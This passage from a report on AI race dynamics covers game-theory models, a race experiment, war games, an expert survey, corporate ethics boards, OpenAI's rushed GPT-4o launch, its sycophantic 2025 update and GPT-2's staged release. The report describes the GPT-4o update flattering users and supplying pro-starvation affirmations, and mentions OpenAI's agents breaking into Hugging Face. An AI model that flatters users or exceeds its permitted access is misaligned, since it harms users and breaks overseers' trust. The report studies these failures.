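The five conditions that Askell and colleagues thought favourable to cooperation correspond quite closely to quantities in these models. A small loss for a company that cooperates alone is like a low *e* in Armstrong's race, and a small gain from exploiting a careful rival is like a low α in Qi's. Prize-sharing is supposed to produce large shared gains. In Armstrong's model, failing to cooperate can bring large shared losses, since a disaster gives everyone 0, yet the teams still take risks. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that firms race towards an expected loss. Fear of a common disaster is evidently not enough by itself, and much depends on the remaining condition, trust.

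*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that trust could be easier to achieve than people think. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Many advocates of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Companies A and B moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the reward for cutting a review short fell from 4 to 2. In a trust dilemma, verification can work even if it is far from perfect, because each side prefers to cooperate with a partner who is probably honest. The paper is about states and superintelligence, where the danger of racing is extreme. For an ordinary product update, the temptation to cheat may well be larger than the danger, in which case the prisoner's dilemma is the better description.

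In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han and colleagues compared two ways to decide which AI developers to punish. In their model, punishing every developer that takes risks can do harm, because some fast development is worth its risk to society. They proposed letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and punishing only those that break it. This led to good outcomes for society across the short races they studied. Developers that never make the promise escape the penalty, so the approach works only if they have some reason to make it.

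It can be hard to convince competitors that there is a danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes two labs that each receive private warnings of danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that hears a rival's warning may suspect a trick to slow it down. Because labs fear falling behind, they also require too high a level of risk before they act, so even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence makes the distrust worse.

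According to this paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. In Armstrong's race, however, that is also when the leader has the least room for safety. A developer with a long lead can be careful, but others may not believe its reasons until a rival is near enough to check the evidence, and by then the rival is also ready to overtake. Outside evaluators who can examine both labs might ease this problem, since a lab would not have to take its competitor's word.

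### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that competitors work out what is best for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

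Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Players also earned small sums each round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
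|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30% risk. Players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

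From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would behave more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently from what their original model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

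The payoffs may explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred people no more than a maximum of 60%. In a game of nine rounds, the average that the rules imply, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 units with a 60% maximum and 7 with a 90% maximum, so both would do better if they always chose Safe. But a player facing someone who always chooses Safe needs only one Unsafe move to win the whole prize. The full 90% risk applies only to a player who chooses Unsafe in every round, so one such move in nine carries a 10% risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 units to 99.

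In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe. Players in this group who chose Unsafe were therefore responding reasonably to a small risk that fell only on themselves, not failing to cooperate.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after the data did not support their predictions. The clearest was imitation. In an analysis that accounted for the maximum risk, the player's own moves and the state of the race, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. People who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. The imitation effect is uncertain, however, because some pairs may have contained two bolder people. The researchers had planned to use a type of analysis that allows pairs to differ in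 their underlying tendency to choose Unsafe. In that analysis, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step further behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048, where values below 0.05 count as significant) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more. In the simpler analyses, which do not separate these situations, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices overall, which is not very surprising because Unsafe moves are how players get ahead. The claim that falling behind drives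 unsafe development is therefore still a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

The researchers also built a model with four simple types of player. One always chooses Safe, one always chooses Unsafe, and the other two copy the rival's last move after starting with Safe or Unsafe respectively. The model reproduced the general pattern across the groups but left much of what people did unexplained, and it fitted best when the simulated players responded only weakly to their payoffs.

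The experiment shows that many people will take personal risks to win a race even when the possible penalty is severe. Unlike a participant playing for twenty minutes and a few pounds, a company has staff whose job is to object, customers who may leave, and a lasting reputation. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the dispute over AI releases is mostly about harm to other people. Companies might take more risk than the participants did, since others would suffer part of the harm, or less, since they have more to lose.

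### Forty-three role-play games

Role-playing games can include institutions that a two-button experiment omits. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies, for example the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies, assign researchers to projects and negotiate, and can keep some actions secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compiles three facilitators' impressions from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

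When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They put a lot of effort into telling governments that safety was important, but often gave it low priority themselves. Deception was common, and one example in the paper has Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance the frontier before safety research is complete, then advancing it in secret. Teams usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, through nationalisation or a partnership with the companies. Policy tended to be slow and reactive.

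Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the game's final turn. Each then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. This is another form of the problem of the most optimistic reviewer. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification, though the ending still usually depended on dice.

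These findings are plausible, but they are weak evidence about how companies behave. The facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also exchanged lessons along the way, so their impressions are not independent. They acknowledge these problems in the paper. The designers also deliberately made companies race ahead of governments unless the governments act early, so the games cannot be evidence that companies would do so in reality.

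At least 39 games included AI experts or people training to become experts, and four took place at AI companies, so the players were not a random group either. Such players may understand the incentives well, but they may also have read the same arguments about AI races as the designers and act them out. The games are probably most useful for showing how an agreement can fail, for instance through a secret research project, so that people writing a real agreement can prepare for it.

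### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave this risk, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate fell to about 7% if governments and companies instead made pragmatic, cost-effective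 efforts to reduce risks. This drop of about ten percentage points was among the largest for the 24 risks.

The experts apparently think that races are dangerous but that people can do something about them. The study did not define the pragmatic efforts in detail, so one expert may have imagined better release reviews and another an international treaty. The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see the same collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, so they think voluntary action is not enough.

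The percentages summarise opinions that have no track record of accuracy. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, which may especially worry them, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. When all the experts could name their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices, although it had tied for the highest average severity. A financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths also both count as catastrophes, although the financial loss is far more likely.

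The Delphi study shares some researchers with the other work on races. Alexander Saeri also led the sessions in which the Intelligence Rising facilitators pooled their impressions, and The Anh Han, who co-wrote the experiment, is among the study's contributing authors. Because a fairly small group of researchers has produced much of this evidence, their agreement that competition threatens safety should count for somewhat less than agreement among the same number of independent papers. Records of what companies did when a rival was close behind should count for more.

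## Ethics review boards in universities and companies

A review could fail because developers compete, but it would also fail at a company without competitors if the reviewers had too little time or no authority to stop a release. Ethics boards at universities and technology companies, most of them older than today's release reviews, help separate these causes.

### A review tied to money

Stanford University began its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill a gap left by the institutional review boards that American universities already had. Those boards protect people who take part in research, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. An AI project without human participants could therefore go ahead without anybody asking how it might affect the public. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford's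 institute for human-centred AI withheld grants until researchers had completed the new review.

Applicants wrote a statement about the harm their project might do to society, particular groups and the rest of the world. In early versions they tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific design decisions that would reduce it. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from another. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals, and some applicants had to answer its questions before it would recommend funding.

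In its first year the review covered 41 proposals. The panel asked the researchers to respond to questions on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones. For a large project to build AI tutors, the panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design for a classroom with a teacher present and to test the system on diverse groups of students.

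The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. It could delay funding, which gave applicants a good reason to answer, but it could not stop a project by itself because the institute made the final decision.

In a survey of researchers on the small projects, 58% said the review had influenced their design. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in the journal PNAS, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. Nobody from 12 of the 35 projects replied. If the review influenced none of those projects, the share would fall to roughly 38%.

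Interviews with 16 researchers suggest that the review had a more modest effect. Four could name something they had changed, and two of them had made significant changes. One was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's points might have mattered if the project had not already had its data.

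These findings are all self-reported, and people may overstate how much they learned from a process that their funder requires. The study had no comparison group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few of them had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. No one checked whether the finished projects did less harm.

The panel's written comments are better evidence for a narrower claim, that outside readers notice risks a project's own team leaves out, even when the project looks harmless. Panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 of the 25 that they passed without asking for a reply.

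By late 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One proposal was for an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, which could also be used to find poisons. The researchers promised to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned for help. The review's staff then developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This account comes from the review's organisers, but it does at least describe something the researchers did.

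Stanford's reviewers had two advantages that a release review usually lacks. They saw projects at the start, when plans were easy to change, and applicants needed their approval to receive a grant. Academics compete too, but waiting a few extra weeks for a grant to begin probably doesn't put them far behind their rivals. A company reviewing a finished model has already paid to train it, and every week of delay postpones revenue.

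### Ethics staff without a veto

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed these staff but could ignore them. Product managers controlled the time and budget, and senior leaders set the launch dates. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

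Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it. By then, even good advice meant rushed changes or a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage, as Stanford's panel did.

Companies also rewarded what they could measure. An intern at a business that depended on user engagement said his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw anyone do so. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. Frequent reorganisations made the work harder because staff who relied on persuasion kept losing the colleagues they had persuaded. The intern, for example, had three bosses in three months.

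Frontier developers have since addressed part of this problem by defining capability levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. These give safety staff the kind of threshold that those engineers wanted, though the decision on GPT-6.1 still depended on judgement.

In these interviews, the obstacle was mainly internal. Leaders set deadlines to beat investors' expectations, and nobody below them had the authority to delay a launch on ethical grounds. Rivals may well have influenced the investors, and the study cannot separate the two pressures. But an agreement between companies to stop racing would not have given ethics staff that authority. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. They mostly liked this arrangement, and their employers had evidently not needed to wait for the rest of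 the industry before adopting it.

The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been unable to talk.

A later interview study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), found much the same, including the rule that "product makes the final call". Some interviewees, who worked on generative AI at different companies, said that certain problems that dominated the news after a release were known inside the company beforehand, but fixing them was not a priority. Better testing would not have helped in those cases, because the failure was in deciding what to do about known problems. Several interviewees also thought it impossible to fix every ethical problem before a launch, so releasing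 a product with a known fault isn't always negligent. It depends on how bad the fault is and whether the person deciding has any reason to care about it.

### Meta's plan to automate reviews

Reviewers also lose influence if most products never reach them. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) cited internal documents, obtained by the broadcaster NPR, showing that the owner of Facebook and Instagram planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, Meta had relied almost entirely on people to assess whether new features might violate privacy, harm minors or spread false content.

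Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet. Before launching, the team would confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. The Public's Radio reported from the same documents that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

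Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions and leave complex cases to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Products in the European Union would go through a separate process. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Meta representative as saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", although he confirmed some of NPR's reporting on how the company would use AI.

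Both accounts could be true. If nine in ten features really are low-risk, automating those reviews would give people more time for the others. Bernstein and colleagues similarly thought that having staff sort proposals first could spare Stanford's professors about half of them. But it is hard to know which cases are low-risk. If Meta automated 900 of 1,000 feature reviews and wrongly classed 2% of those 900 features as low-risk, 18 risky features would launch without human review.

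Such mistakes could be common when the information comes from the team that wants approval, since Stanford's panel often found risks that applicants had left out. Stanford's researchers had asked for more specific questions, and a detailed questionnaire might catch more than Stanford's short prompt did, but it would still miss whatever its designers had not thought to ask about.

Under Meta's plan, the team that wanted to launch a routine feature would also hold most of the power to stop it. Meta's wish for speed is an internal incentive, regardless of how much its competitors contribute to it. The plan covered social media features, so it is only indirect evidence of how Meta reviews frontier models.

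### Two outside boards

Companies have also appointed outside advisers. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people to advise Google on difficult questions such as facial recognition. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and the announcement gave them no power over launches. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

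Google dissolved its ethics council because of a protest by its own employees. Nearly 2,500 of them had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, several experts argued that the council would have needed real authority anyway, and one doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that change so quickly. Only the writer Adam Greenfield mentioned competition. He could not imagine any such panel's advice overriding the market or the perceived need to compete, though the council closed too soon to test his prediction.

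The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, worked with the company for about four years and had some success. Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) cites both decisions as signs of the members' influence.

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. Within weeks, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant surveillance. His announcement came days after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board's chairman had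 begged him not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who later criticised OpenAI's case for gradual release.

Smith could overrule the board because it was only advisory. He presented the drones as an answer to school shootings, and pressure from a rival probably doesn't explain his haste. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon told investors more than 95% of American state and local police agencies already used its technology. A dominant company set aside a careful review, so weak competition does not guarantee that executives will listen to a review board.

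### Are such boards just publicity?

KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* describes sceptics who see corporate ethics boards as "mere window dressing" by companies more interested in profit. Their suspicion is reasonable. Even at Stanford, 73% of the researchers surveyed agreed that the ethics review had made public criticism of their project less likely. Bernstein and colleagues recommend such reviews to companies partly to manage reputational risk, but they also warn that a panel that is too gentle can become "ethicswashing".

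A board set up for publicity can still change products. Axon may have wanted its board to improve its image, but it shipped its cameras without facial recognition. Ali and colleagues also consider "ethics washing" too simple a description of the companies they studied, because ethics staff got some problems fixed, though unreliably and at some risk to their careers.

When a company advertises its ethics board, members can withdraw the credibility they lend it by resigning. Axon was ready to proceed with its drone programme despite an 8–4 board vote against it, but paused the programme after nine members publicly resigned. Public resignation may be the closest thing an advisory board has to a veto, but it works only if outsiders are paying attention, and each member can use it only once.

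Axon paused the project but did not abandon it. In 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, though it had not put an armed drone on sale by that September. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had resigned from the board, concluded that ethics needs law to back it up. Axon had meanwhile appointed a new advisory council headed by one of its own executive vice-presidents. The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's recommendations appeared to be gone.

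## GPT-4o: the launch of 2024 and the update of 2025

OpenAI made two decisions about GPT-4o, for a time the default model in ChatGPT, that help to distinguish competitive pressure from poor judgement. In May 2024 it launched the model one day before Google's developer conference, after a hurried round of safety tests. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Competitive pressure seems to have mattered much more in the 2024 launch.

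### One week of tests

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply a new procedure for measuring catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed this work into one week to meet a launch date chosen by the company's leaders. The Post cited three anonymous sources. One complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

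OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

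The fallback plan was sensible, and it makes it harder to call OpenAI reckless. But it protected the public only from dangers that testers could find in a week, and it kept the launch date fixed whatever they found. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. However, employees had expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report any danger that a longer test would have revealed.

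### Did Google set the date?

The Post's article did not explain why OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May. The claim that Google was the reason comes mainly from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* reports their further allegations that OpenAI had planned a release in late 2024, until Altman learned that Google would present a new version of its Gemini chatbot on 14 May. He then allegedly chose 13 May and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

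Later suits repeat the allegation, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and one by the state of Florida, described in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The repetition adds little evidence. The Lines complaint quotes the remark about the party and Florida's quotes the word "squeezed", but both were already in the Post's article. The important additions to the Post's account are the original date, the motive and Altman's intervention, which are still allegations. According to Gizmodo, the Raine family's lawyer expects to show a jury that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release.

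The courts have been slow to reach such questions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. A federal judge let a related suit continue in April, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that he decided only whether it could run alongside a similar case in state court. Sacks relies on product liability to keep AI companies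 careful, but more than two and a half years after the launch, it was still unclear whether that law covers ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and attributes it at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. In its answer to the complaint, the company says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI has also argued that GPT-4o went through extensive mental-health evaluations before launch, Times of AI reports.

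OpenAI may have rushed the launch because of Google's conference, but the rush may not have caused the harm described in the lawsuits. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model talks to a distressed teenager. More red teaming could have helped if the red team had tried long conversations of that kind.

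The allegation is at least plausible as an account of competition. A company gets more attention by launching a day before its rival than a day after, so even a short delay can do serious harm. Two more weeks would have tripled the testing time, but OpenAI would have lost all of that advantage. It would still be wrong to call the episode a race to the bottom without evidence that Google shortened its own tests in response.

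### From months to days

A year later the hurry seemed to have become normal. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testing groups only days to evaluate new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article, its eight sources familiar with the matter described less thorough tests with fewer resources. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this reckless and said now was the time for more caution.

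According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times' sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Armstrong's model predicts this when a leader's advantage shrinks, and OpenAI had fewer close rivals when it tested GPT-4. But testing could also get shorter because a company that has tested several models knows better what to look for and can automate more of the work, or because a new model differs only slightly from the last one. Reports of fewer resources for testing count against that explanation, though they all come from a single newspaper investigation. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred the publication to the company's updated safety framework.

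### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

Less than two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. A sycophantic model gives responses aimed at pleasing the user, even when they are dishonest or encourage something harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a release review failed, although the company was reporting on its own review.

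OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

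An invented example shows how several harmless changes can combine to do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each reply's total score is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

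If the weight starts at 20% and two separate changes each add ten percentage points, training still favours the honest reply after either change alone, but favours flattery after both. A company that tests each change separately would find nothing wrong.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which run it on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Steven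 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had an entire section on it.

The only warning came from experts who talked to the model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

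OpenAI gave the users' approval too much weight. The company had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then used similar ratings to judge whether the training had worked. If people tend to reward flattery, that bias affects the training and the test in the same way, so the test can't reveal it. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were more independent evidence than the users' ratings.

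OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

### Would a monopolist have made the same mistake?

In its account of the 2025 failure, OpenAI does not mention a rival or a deadline. That is weak evidence that competition played no part, since a company accused of rushing its models has good reason to avoid the subject. It is more informative that OpenAI would probably have lost very little by testing for another week. The release was the latest of several updates to the personality and helpfulness of a model already on sale, and OpenAI expected users to find it fairly subtle. When the company withdrew it, customers went back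 to the previous version. If OpenAI had waited, no rival's release would have caused the same harm in the meantime.

A monopolist could easily have made this mistake. It would also want to know whether users liked its product, might train on their ratings, and could trust a favourable trial over a few uneasy experts. An agreement between developers to slow down would have added the missing test only if the agreement required it.

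Competition may still have had an indirect effect. Users who dislike one chatbot can switch to another, which gives each developer a reason to value their immediate approval. In its first statement on the episode, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But even a company without rivals earns more when people use its product more often, which is the incentive the intern in Ali and colleagues' study described.

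The 2024 launch is different because Google's timetable could explain OpenAI's choice of date. If the lawsuits are right that it does, OpenAI would probably have tested for longer had Google planned nothing that week. If they are wrong, OpenAI's leaders chose a date that suited them and left too little time for testing, and a company without competitors could have done the same.

### What is known about harm

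Any fault in ChatGPT could reach many of the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used it each week. Users reported that the updated model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). In one exchange, described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Examples like this show that the danger was real, but not how many people the update harmed during the few days it was available.

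The lawsuits concern a much longer period than the week of the faulty update. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025, and her mother's complaint describes about 18 months of troubling conversations, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback removed an extreme form of a fault that existed before the update and remained after the rollback.

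Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. On that view, the flattery was partly a business strategy, and a better test would have prevented it only if someone had the authority to act on the result. OpenAI describes the flattery as an oversight, and its quick withdrawal of the update fits that account better than the states' view. The withdrawal does not show what the company intended for the versions it kept.

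### Did the reviews change?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. These changes address the failure OpenAI described, and they are an example of a company learning from a harm it could still reverse.

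There is less evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promises. According to Tech Policy Press, the Raine family's lawyers objected that the safety report for GPT-5, a later model, relied almost entirely on isolated prompts, even though the danger lay in long conversations. The eight states accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with too little testing. Both claims come from parties suing the company, and neither is about how OpenAI reviewed later updates to GPT-4o.

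OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that its reviews changed, because the company based it on the model's behaviour. In early 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and they rarely blocked a launch directly. But before that decision OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and the break-in may have done more to change its reviews than the flattering GPT-4o update did.

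## Holding a model back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Critics of both GPT-4o decisions say that OpenAI released a model too soon. Developers have also sometimes kept a finished model from the public because they feared misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In each case someone else soon released a roughly comparable model, so it is possible to estimate how much time withholding the model gained and to ask how people used that time.

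### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. When the company announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision to limit the release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

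OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2 in May 2019 and published successively larger versions. The full model came out on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

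These decisions depended partly on what others could do. One reason OpenAI gave for the second release, in May, was that many others could already train a similar system.

### Two students and $50,000

OpenAI did not expect to be the only one with the full model for long. It wrote in February that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped only that fewer of them would publish at first, leaving time to discuss the risks.

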